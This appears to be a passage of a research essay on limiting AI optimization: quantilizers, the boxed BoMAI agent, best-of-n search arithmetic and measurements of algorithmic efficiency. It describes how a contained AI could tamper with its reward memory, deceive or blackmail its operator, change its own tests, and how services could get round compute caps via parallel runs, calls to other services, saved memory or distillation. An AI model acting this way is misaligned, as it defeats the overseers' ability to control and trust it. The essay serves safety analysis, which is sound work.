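| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Selecting the better half of the outputs clearly improves on imitation. As the selected fraction shrinks below half, the bad output makes up a growing share of it. Developers who could see only the proxy would get no warning, because its average rises all the way down the table.

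### The base distribution and repeated runs

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people doing a job cause a disaster one time in 100, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one every time without exceeding Taylor's limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, then asks where to find a heap one could trust. The usual suggestion is to use human behavior as the base distribution. That works for driving a van, but there is no record of human behavior to use for jobs that no person can do.

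Services also run many times. At one disaster in 10,000 runs, a million runs bring up to 100 disasters, compared with one under the base distribution. The risk grows even more if the harm comes from a combination of choices. For example, a narrow street may be safe for one van but not for two. If random planning sends each van there one time in 1,000, the two vans meet there one time in a million. If a separate 0.01-quantilizer plans each route, each van may go there one time in 10, and they meet one time in 100. The risk has grown by a factor of 10,000, although each planner stayed within its own limit of a factor of 100. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly, and an economy of services would consist largely of such cases.

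Carey asks what hidden costs must be like for quantilizing to be the best choice. Taylor's result assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can make an action much worse but not much better. If hidden effects can also be hugely good, the base distribution may look harmless only because the good and bad effects cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the bad actions while dropping the good ones. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

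If no action can do more than a certain amount of hidden damage, a maximizer is guaranteed at least the best available score minus that amount, and either maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. So when something outside a service already limits the damage it can do, there may be no reason to weaken the service's search.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple video-game tasks in which the proxy differed from the real aim. A car was meant to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations. They did better on the real aim than the maximizers in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation with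 the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the results only weakly support the theory, though they do support the worry about maximizers.

In the post *when to use quantilization*, Carey adds the condition that a result only modestly better than the human demonstrations has to be enough. A company that buys a superhuman engineering service probably wants more than that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection to limiting the amount of optimization in general. According to the report, such a limit would restrict the system's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless, and probably wouldn't be worth the loss in performance.

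It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for difficult work. Drawing many samples from the base distribution and ranking them works when q is 0.01, but is impractical when only one sample in a billion is a good solution. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who favors a different kind of cautious AI calls training quantilizers an open problem.

Language-model developers use a related method. When they train a model to score well with a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings), they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which serves as the base distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the result of this training departs further from the ideal as the reward model's errors grow and as the penalty shrinks. Developers choose the penalty for performance as well as safety.

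### A strong optimizer in a locked room

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter instead left the search as strong as possible. Hutter had earlier devised AIXI, the ideal agent from the argument between Shah and Hobson. AIXI would eventually try to seize control of its own reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen et al., 2020) describes a variant, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that has no reason to do so.

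BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends when it reaches a time limit.

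BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase it. This is Drexler's argument from time limits, but Shah's exception doesn't apply because BoMAI has no internet connection to exploit during the episode.

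Nothing limits BoMAI's search inside the room. BoMAI keeps a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict what it will see and what reward it will get. At the start of each episode, it takes the most probable model and computes the best possible plan under that model. It sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while the mentor takes over less and less often. They expect it to become far better than any human.

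The locked door isn't quite enough, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise and might learn the wrong thing. The computer stores each reward as a number in memory. BoMAI might come to believe that this number is what counts, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes it. That belief would fit everything BoMAI had seen as long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

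Their answer is to make such models expensive. Each world-model has unlimited memory for working out what happens between episodes, but only ℓ cells of memory for what happens during one. Before BoMAI has seen any evidence, the weight of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

If β is one half, a model that needs 20 more memory cells starts out about a million times less probable. A model that tracks only the room doesn't have to track the outside world until the episode is over. A model that links the reward to outside events has to track them during the episode too, so it needs more memory and starts out less probable.

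This is probably the closest the theory comes to working out Drexler's claim that penalizing computation removes unnecessary modeling of the world. But the penalty applies to only one use of memory, and Cohen and colleagues chose it to make one kind of belief unlikely.

### What the theorem establishes

The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that the true description of the world is among BoMAI's world-models, which is why the collection has to be so large and why nobody could run the algorithm. The second is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during the episode than the true one does. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, according to it, an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

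The theorem then reads, in words:

as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1

The argument is by contradiction. With enough experience, BoMAI's preferred model becomes very accurate. With a small enough β, it is very likely that BoMAI eventually stops preferring models that need more memory than the truth. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would need more memory than the truth, so BoMAI can't keep preferring one.

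"From some episode onward" could mean the tenth episode or the ten-billionth. The theorem gives no way to calculate which, and a dangerous plan in an early episode would not contradict it. Cohen and colleagues address this only informally, outside the proof. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible, especially if the mentor demonstrates this.

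In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter acknowledge that the evidence for their memory assumption is thin. They compared ten simulated tasks from a public leaderboard, using neural network width as a stand-in for memory. Larger tasks tended to need wider networks, but two versions of a walking task with the same number of variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600. A better test would compare a task with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data for this.

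Even if the proof and its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only what BoMAI has reason to seek, so its output could still be harmful. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, and a correct answer gets more reward than a wrong one only if the operator can tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues don't consider such deception dangerous, because developers can discover it and adjust the system. They suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal, or putting two agents in the room to debate each other. This may work for proposals that people can test slowly. But the operator might take a plan like the one in Wei Dai's cancer example out of the room and act on it before anyone found the mistake.

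"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. The paper answers that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by leaving the room and doing nothing.

### How much of the room ordinary services have

A translation service is in a fairly similar position to BoMAI. If its score depends only on a comparison with a good translation, nothing it could do elsewhere would raise the score. People will still use the translation, and a subtle error in a medical leaflet could hurt someone, but the injury would not raise the score.

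BoMAI's argument gives no protection when a programming service has internet access, because the service might rent another computer, copy an answer from somewhere or change the tests that determine its score, all before the episode ends. The argument doesn't cover a self-driving car either, since the car has to act on the outside world to do its job. And if clients rate an advisory service a month later, its score depends on events after the conversation, however short the conversation was.

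Developers can meet one of BoMAI's conditions without a sealed room by training a system only on short-term results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* prefers this myopic training to weaker optimization because it leaves short-term performance intact, and researchers have experimented with it. Myopic training removes the reward for long-term schemes but doesn't stop a system from using its internet connection in the next ten minutes.

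The theorem's account of learning doesn't carry over either. BoMAI never stops correcting its beliefs, and its design penalizes the dangerous ones. A released service may have stopped learning, in which case it keeps whatever training left in it, and no theorem shows that its model of how it earns its score is benign.

### Goal, effort and barrier

A bound on the goal, a bound on effort and a barrier around the episode are separate restrictions, and the broomstick can have any of them without the others. Its goal covers only one cauldron and ends at 1 pm, so it gains nothing from filling a second cauldron or having power tomorrow, but it still floods the workshop today.

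If the broomstick were a 0.01-quantilizer based on what human apprentices do, it would flood the workshop at most 100 times as often as they do. Mickey would not need to lock any doors or foresee everything that might go wrong, but the broomstick would be only somewhat better than a good apprentice.

If he instead locked the broomstick in until 1 pm with a fixed supply of water, it would probably use all the water in the room, but it would have no way to gain from the neighbor's well, however cleverly it searched. This protection doesn't depend on weak search, which is the best theoretical support for Drexler's position. It does depend on a lock that the broomstick can't open, and a cleverer broomstick is harder to keep locked in.

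If a service has internet access and its objective penalizes only some harms, neither its containment nor its objective rules out harmful solutions. Much then depends on how strongly the service selects among possible solutions, measured in bits. A quantilizer sets this directly, while the limits on time and resources in Drexler's definition set it only indirectly, through the service's search method.

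## Arithmetic: how much search fits in a fixed budget

The number of bits of selection a service can get from a fixed budget depends on its search method. Some methods need double the budget for each extra bit, while others can gain a bit with every step. The same limit can therefore keep one service's search weak but hardly restrain another's.

### Blind search

The simplest method is to generate n candidates independently, score them all and keep the best. Developers of language models call this best-of-n sampling and use it widely, since it needs only a model that writes answers and a program that scores them. On average, a share of 1/(n + 1) of everything the model could have written would score at least as high as the winner. This gives

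bits of selection ≈ log₂(n)

although the exact average is a little under one bit higher. A thousand candidates give about 10 bits and a million give about 20, so each further bit takes as many new candidates as the whole search so far. *Measuring Optimization Power* has the example of shuffling the letters of a book at random in the hope of getting a play as good as Shakespeare's. A trillion shuffles would give only about 40 bits, which is far too few.

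Now suppose that a share p of the candidates is harmful. The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the n candidates is, so

chance of a harmful winner ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n × p

The exact chance of getting any particular answer comes from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n sampling returns the answer with probability

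Fⁿ − Gⁿ

The difference between F and G is the answer's ordinary probability, and raising both to the nth power multiplies that difference by at most n. Taylor's bound for quantilizers has the same form, with 1/q in place of n.

A cap on n is therefore a safety measure, but like a quantilizer, it only limits how far the risk can rise above the base rate. With a cap of 1,000, a base rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 1,000, but the cap guarantees nothing if the base rate is already one in 1,000.

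The formula also shows when Drexler is right that more search makes a service safer. If every harmful answer scores below the median, the best of 20 is harmful less than once in a million runs. The n-fold increase happens only when harmful answers are scored too high and rank near the top.

Some services have so few options that more search eventually adds nothing. Best-of-n sampling shifts a model's output by at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, measured as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Many papers had given this formula as the exact shift, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, and the shift never exceeds one bit however many samples it draws, because more samples can't improve on the better answer. Similarly, a program that chooses among 35 chess moves can't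 get more than about 5 bits of selection from one choice.

### Five years of better algorithms

Suppose a company gives a design service enough computation in each episode to generate and score 1,000 candidates. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is close to published estimates for language models, then after five years the service can generate and score 1,000 × 3⁵ = 243,000 candidates with the same amount of computation.

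The table assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and that one candidate in a million is harmful.

| Year | Candidates | Bits of selection | Expected best score (standard deviations above average) | Upper limit on the chance of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9,000 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27,000 | 14.7 | 4.1 | 2.7% |
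| 4 | 81,000 | 16.3 | 4.3 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 243,000 | 17.9 | 4.6 | 24.3% |

The best score rises by only about 40% with 243 times as many candidates, so the company might think the service has hardly changed. But the upper bound on the chance of harm rises 243-fold. If the harmful candidates happen to have the highest scores, the actual chance of harm in year 5 is about 22%.

The winners also come from a part of the distribution that the service rarely reached before. About one candidate in 32,000 scores more than 4 standard deviations above average. The service finds such a candidate in about 3% of its runs in year 0 and in almost every run by year 5. If the company still relies on careful tests from year 0, it is relying on tests that included very few designs of the kind that clients now receive.

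Whether those designs are bad depends on the errors in the proxy objective. Suppose the score is the design's true value plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with the same spread, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in true value, so the winning designs keep getting better. If the errors are usually tiny but occasionally huge, the highest scores will come mostly from errors. Researchers can't calculate which kind of error a real proxy has, so they have to optimize it harder and harder and see whether the designs keep improving.

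The table of driving times in the delivery example has the second kind of error. With 243 times the budget and no change to its design, the random planner would try about 680,000 orders, and the share of its runs that use the closed street would rise from roughly 3% to more than 99%.

The company could cap the number of candidates at 1,000 instead of capping the computation. Faster algorithms would then reduce the computation per episode without adding draws, and the limit on harm would stay at 0.1%. This works as long as the service draws its candidates blindly and the share of harmful ones stays the same.

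### Search that learns from each step

Suppose the dispatcher wants to know the latest second of the day at which the van can leave and still be back by six. If a departure time works, every earlier one works too, so the planner can use binary search. It tests noon, discards half the day, and repeats with the half that remains. This finds the right second among 86,400 in 17 tests, gaining about one bit from each. Testing seconds at random would take tens of thousands of tests. With 1,000 tests, blind search gains about 10 bits, while binary search could gain 1,000 bits on a problem with enough options.

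Few problems are that orderly. Chess is more typical. It has some structure to exploit, and programmers have measured its search for decades. A position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that considers every move four plies ahead (a ply is one player's move) has to examine 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. Looking eight plies ahead means examining about 2.25 trillion.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with much less work. Say the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining another one. If it sees a reply that wins its queen, it can drop the new move immediately, without looking at the other 34 replies. It saves most when it happens to look at the best moves first. In that case the number of final positions at a depth of d plies, with w moves in each position, is

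w^(d/2) + w^(d/2) − 1 (for even d)

At eight plies, this is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million, so the program can look twice as far ahead as a plain four-ply search with about twice the work.

Programs had come close to this best case by 1994. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) lists four chess programs that examined between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum. In the paper's tests of chess, checkers and Othello programs, when a position away from the deepest levels of the search allowed the program to stop early, the first move it tried was enough more than 90% of the time. Chess programs can also remember positions that they reach again through a different order of moves, which cuts the minimum for nine plies by another factor of four. Plaat and colleagues concluded that even this minimum was too high, since a program could choose whichever refutation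 takes the least work to check.

Later engines also skip moves that look unpromising, at the risk of missing a good one. *Branching Factor of top engines*, a post on the TalkChess forum, counts the positions that several of them examined at increasing depths. For the engine Houdini 3, each extra ply multiplied the number by only 1.86 on average. The growth rate determines how much further ahead a program can look when its budget buys 243 times as many positions:

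| Method | Growth per extra ply | Extra plies from a 243-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Examine every move | 35 | 1.5 |
| Alpha-beta pruning, best case | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Houdini 3 | 1.86 | 8.9 |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, because Houdini skips many moves at each ply. It still shows that a more efficient method gets more from both today's budget and every later increase.

The n × p guarantee doesn't hold for this kind of search. The exact route planner uses as many additions as it would take to add up 2,560 complete routes. If it had drawn that many routes at random, it would have picked a closed-street route at most 2.5% of the time, but it picks one every time. It assembles the best route from parts, so it can pick a bad route however rare such routes are among random ones.

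Language models can also guide their search. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a model trained to direct another model's attempts at mathematics problems. With this guidance, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was 20.2 percentage points higher than with blind repeated sampling. The directing model produced about half of this gain before it had any special training. A cap of 128 attempts would not distinguish the guided system from the blind one.

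Guided search can also run into diminishing returns. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess network and measured its strength with different amounts of search. Its Elo rating was 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%. The first 100 searches added about 800 points, while the last 90,000 added fewer than 140. A generous limit on search would make little difference to this program, but a very tight one would weaken it badly.

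### Chess without search

A very tight limit is much less effective if developers can do the searching in advance. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind demonstrate this most clearly in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to evaluate every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of about 15 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy 8,864 days, or 24 years. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations.

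The trained network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without exploring any sequences of moves. In fast online games against people it reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. It can't have memorized most of the solutions, since only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

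The rating overstates what the network can do. Against other programs on Lichess it reached only 2,299, while Stockfish reached 2,713 with the same twentieth of a second per legal move. *CHSM8* (2026) tested the network against Stockfish under other conditions and got 2,505. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because many moves looked equally good to it. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them seemed certain to win, so the network had some help from a search program. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks, since nobody has tested one in slow games.

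Later networks need much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one that outputs a move after processing the board once. It is rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the 2024 network on the same scale, and uses 7.6 billion operations per move instead of 427 billion. A limit of 15 billion operations per move would allow this network but only the smallest one from the 2024 study, which is rated 2,044. The new network learned from games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions before each move, so its training data already contained the results of that search.

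"Without search" means that no separate program explores future moves. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that some of these networks work out a few future moves internally during a single pass. A limit on computation restricts this lookahead but doesn't remove it.

Search during training also has limits. Miłosz and colleagues trained the *Chessformer* network further through self-play, and it learned to solve more puzzles. Almost all the new solutions were moves it had already ranked second or third, and none were moves it had originally given a probability below about 5%. This gives some support to Shah's view that training by small steps improves what a system already tries and rarely finds something entirely new. However, the experiment lasted only about 2,000 steps, and its method kept the network close to its earlier preferences.

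### What training can replace

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace run-time search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and varied how much they searched before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation at run time. This held until the program was hardly searching at all. If the same held for a service, its developers could make up for a 15-fold cut in the resource bound by using ten times as much computation in training. They might do this anyway, since they train a service once and may run it millions of times.

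Jones also found that a player with twice the computation of its opponent won about two thirds of the games. The odds are the same when two people draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. Jones thinks the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, more training has roughly the same effect as blind search over a larger pool of strategies, and each doubling adds about one bit.

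For language models the substitution can be direct. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a model to give in one attempt the kind of answer it would otherwise find by drawing several and keeping the best. With perfect imitation and the same scoring program, it is easy to work out what this does to a cap. The chance that one draw from the new model scores no higher than a given level is Fⁿ. If the service then draws m candidates from it, the chance that all of them do is

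(Fⁿ)ᵐ = Fⁿᵐ

which is what n × m draws from the original model would give. A service that draws 1,000 candidates from a model trained to imitate the best of 1,000 gets 20 bits of selection relative to the original, and its limit on harm is a million times the original base rate. It still draws only 1,000. The n × p guarantee remains true for the new model, but p has gone up.

Real training falls short of this ideal. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reviews studies in which reinforcement learning made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the untrained model solved more problems when both had many attempts, because the trained model's answers had become too similar. In those studies, training mostly moved search from the run into the model and did little to extend it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes how to choose a model's training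 based on how many answers it will generate when it runs, so a developer who expected a strict limit on that number could adjust the training to suit.

### What a limit on each episode leaves out

Even a strict limit on run-time search covers only one episode. A client who wants more search can run 1,000 episodes of 1,000 candidates each and keep the best result. That gives about 20 bits of selection without any episode exceeding its limit.

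Parallel runs help guided search much less if they can't see each other's results. If 1,000 copies of the planner each test one departure time, they divide the day into 1,001 intervals and gain about 10 bits, as blind search would. One planner running 1,000 tests in sequence could gain up to 1,000 bits on a large enough problem. Isolating episodes is therefore a useful restriction in itself, and probably more reliable than limiting their length.

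A service can also get around its limit by calling other services. If each of its 1,000 evaluations calls a service that returns the best of 1,000 candidates, the search covers a million candidates in total. Another layer makes it a billion, or about 30 bits of selection. A single call to an exact solver could provide more selection than that. Developers can count the computation used by every call against the calling service's limit, but this is difficult when another company runs the other service. A limit on money covers such calls better because the other company will want payment, although a call to a well-trained model may cost very little for the amount of selection it contains.

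Saving results between episodes weakens the limit most. Suppose the planner may test only five departure times per episode, which is enough to narrow the day down to a range of 2,700 seconds. If every episode starts from nothing, the planner can never narrow the range further. If it can read where the last episode stopped, it finds the exact second in the fourth episode. A service that fits Drexler's definition has no incentive of its own to save results for the next episode, but its developers have a reason to build in a memory, since otherwise they pay for the same work repeatedly.

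Braun's chess program does this within a game by keeping the part of its search that still applies after each move and continuing from there. Its training does the same on a much larger scale. The program played 3.25 million games against itself, with a budget of 300 to 800 searches for each move, and used the results to improve the network that guided the next games. In total, it ran about 100 billion of these small searches in two and a half days on one eight-processor machine.

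## Measurements: how fast the same budget buys more

The design service tripled its candidates every year under the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient annually. Researchers' estimates of this rate range from about 1.5 to 60 times a year, in large part because they measure different things.

Drexler's resource bound applies to a single episode, so it becomes a weaker limit as run-time efficiency improves and the finished model needs less computation to do the same work. Training efficiency, which lets developers build a model of a given quality with less computation, matters if somebody also limits development.

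The computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance can fall while the computation needed for each answer rises. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, did as well on some tests as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times the computation, but they needed much more computation for each answer.

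### The price of a fixed score

Prices give the best evidence on run-time efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running language models on three tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (a mock AIME exam) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens (word fragments) it read and wrote by the lowest price any provider charged. Their archived price lists ran from April 2024 to October 2025. They then measured how fast the price of achieving a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

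The price fell by 5 to 10 times per year. Cheaper chips and competition between providers account for some of this fall. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so providers can't charge much more than their costs. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a gain of about 3 times per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This is the published figure closest to the rate at which a limit on operations per episode becomes less effective.

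The average combines very different results. On the science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest. The software test had only 21 price points, too few to rule out zero progress.

Prices per token are easier to find but harder to interpret. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and less than $0.50 in early 2026, which means it fell by a factor of roughly four each year. These figures don't account for quality or the number of tokens per answer, both of which rose.

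Energy efficiency has improved less. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) divides the energy each model used by its test score, on three hardware platforms, and finds no detectable trend with release date. When developers replaced a model with a new one of the same size, energy per point typically stayed about the same. But the best models needed 5 to 32 times less energy per point than the oldest ones, depending on the platform. A client trying to get the most from a fixed budget will choose one of the best models, so the average is a poor guide to how long a budget cap will stay effective.

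Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running the tests stayed level or rose even as a given score became much cheaper, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Developers spent the savings on better answers. A company that caps spending at the normal cost of a run will therefore give its services more search every year without changing the cap. A fixed cap does limit a service, since much of the recent improvement came from using more computation, but that also gives the company a reason to raise the cap.

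### Why a small budget may gain less

The best-known figure for training efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. This figure is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 1,000 units of computation and a new one needs 250, the gain is 4.

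Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

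Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing gain depends on scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the size of a large 2023 training run gives a gap of 352 times. In 2022, developers also corrected how they divided computation between larger models and more data, which gives another factor of 3.7 at that size, while everything else gives 2.6.

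The total is about 3,360, of which the two scale-dependent changes account for 1,309. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms:

ln(1,309) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

This is the source of their finding that two changes explain 88% of the reconstructed progress.

If these estimates are right, a low cap on training computation becomes less restrictive only slowly. A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold per year, whereas a gain of 22,000-fold is about 2.5-fold per year. A developer limited to a little computation gets the smaller gain, even if progress at the largest companies looks impressive. Even the larger gain may be mostly a result of growing budgets. Measured against LSTMs, a series of ever larger Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year, although every model uses the same algorithm. Nobody could build the later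 models in that series under a fixed cap.

Two other sources give similar rates for small models. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained every combination of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations for each combination. Better text gave a gain of 12, and better designs gave a gain of 3.7. Together, the newest text and design improved on the oldest by a factor of 1.57 per year.

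The second source is *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by a writer who claims no expertise in training language models. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. The writer guesses that cheaper hardware gave a factor of 6 and that better algorithms, data and use of the machines gave the remaining factor of 100, or about 1.9 times per year.

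### What could make a small cap fail anyway

The scale-dependence result depends on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their lines by about five orders of magnitude. He finds the result persuasive but wants to see the experiment repeated with larger models.

Past research may also be a poor guide to research under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favor large training runs because they kept building larger models. With a fixed budget, they might look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

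Better data could help small models the most. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise concludes that technical progress has its largest effects in models below the frontier.

The most serious problem for a small cap is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. In Ho's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher. A capped service can therefore benefit from progress made outside its cap. The essay on the nature of progress argues that distillation explains most of the threefold yearly gain in run-time efficiency. Nobody has tested this directly,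 but it fits what happened in chess, where a network learned from billions of Stockfish evaluations and then played well without a search program.

Developers can also make up for a cap on each episode by training a small model for longer. Patel and Han say that companies already train their leading models on up to 100 times as much text as would be optimal if only training compute mattered, because this saves computation later. The slow gains at small scale are therefore a safeguard only if someone also caps the development of the service and of any model used to train it.

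### Estimates of ten times a year and more

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. The compute needed fell 60-fold per year by a weighted average of the trends, and 16-fold by the median. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

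Ho objects that each of these trends rests on a handful of models. One trend implies a 30,000-fold gain per year. He also notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If that happened every month, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold in a year. More likely, Grok 4 was an inefficient model. The estimate also counts savings from distillation, and many of the later models reason at length, which moves some of the work from training to run time.

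MIRI's figure describes catch-up, meaning how fast developers can repeat an existing result with less computation. It doesn't show how fast the best models would improve on a fixed budget. But catch-up is often what matters for a cap. If someone chose a cap because no system below it could do something dangerous, the cap fails as soon as one system can, even if its developers succeeded by copying a larger model.

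Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining results from 38 tests, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of about 6 per year. For only the models with the best algorithms, the factor is about 9.

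The formula's weak point is k, which could be estimated only from three families of Llama models, Meta's open-weight series. The second family implies a 4-fold gain per year and the third a 20-fold gain, and the full range is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues deny.

Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was that efficiency grows 10-fold per year, counting the later stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He says this guess could easily change. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of nearly a million. He doubts that better algorithms alone could explain such a gain and thinks much of it came from better data.

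### Fewer experiments for the same result

None of these figures measures how well a system chooses what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this for AI research in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen them. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard.

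The score, called a multiplier, is the computation an expert needed to reach a result divided by the computation the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since then. The faster rate would mean a 16-fold gain per year, but the researchers had less than a year of data for it.

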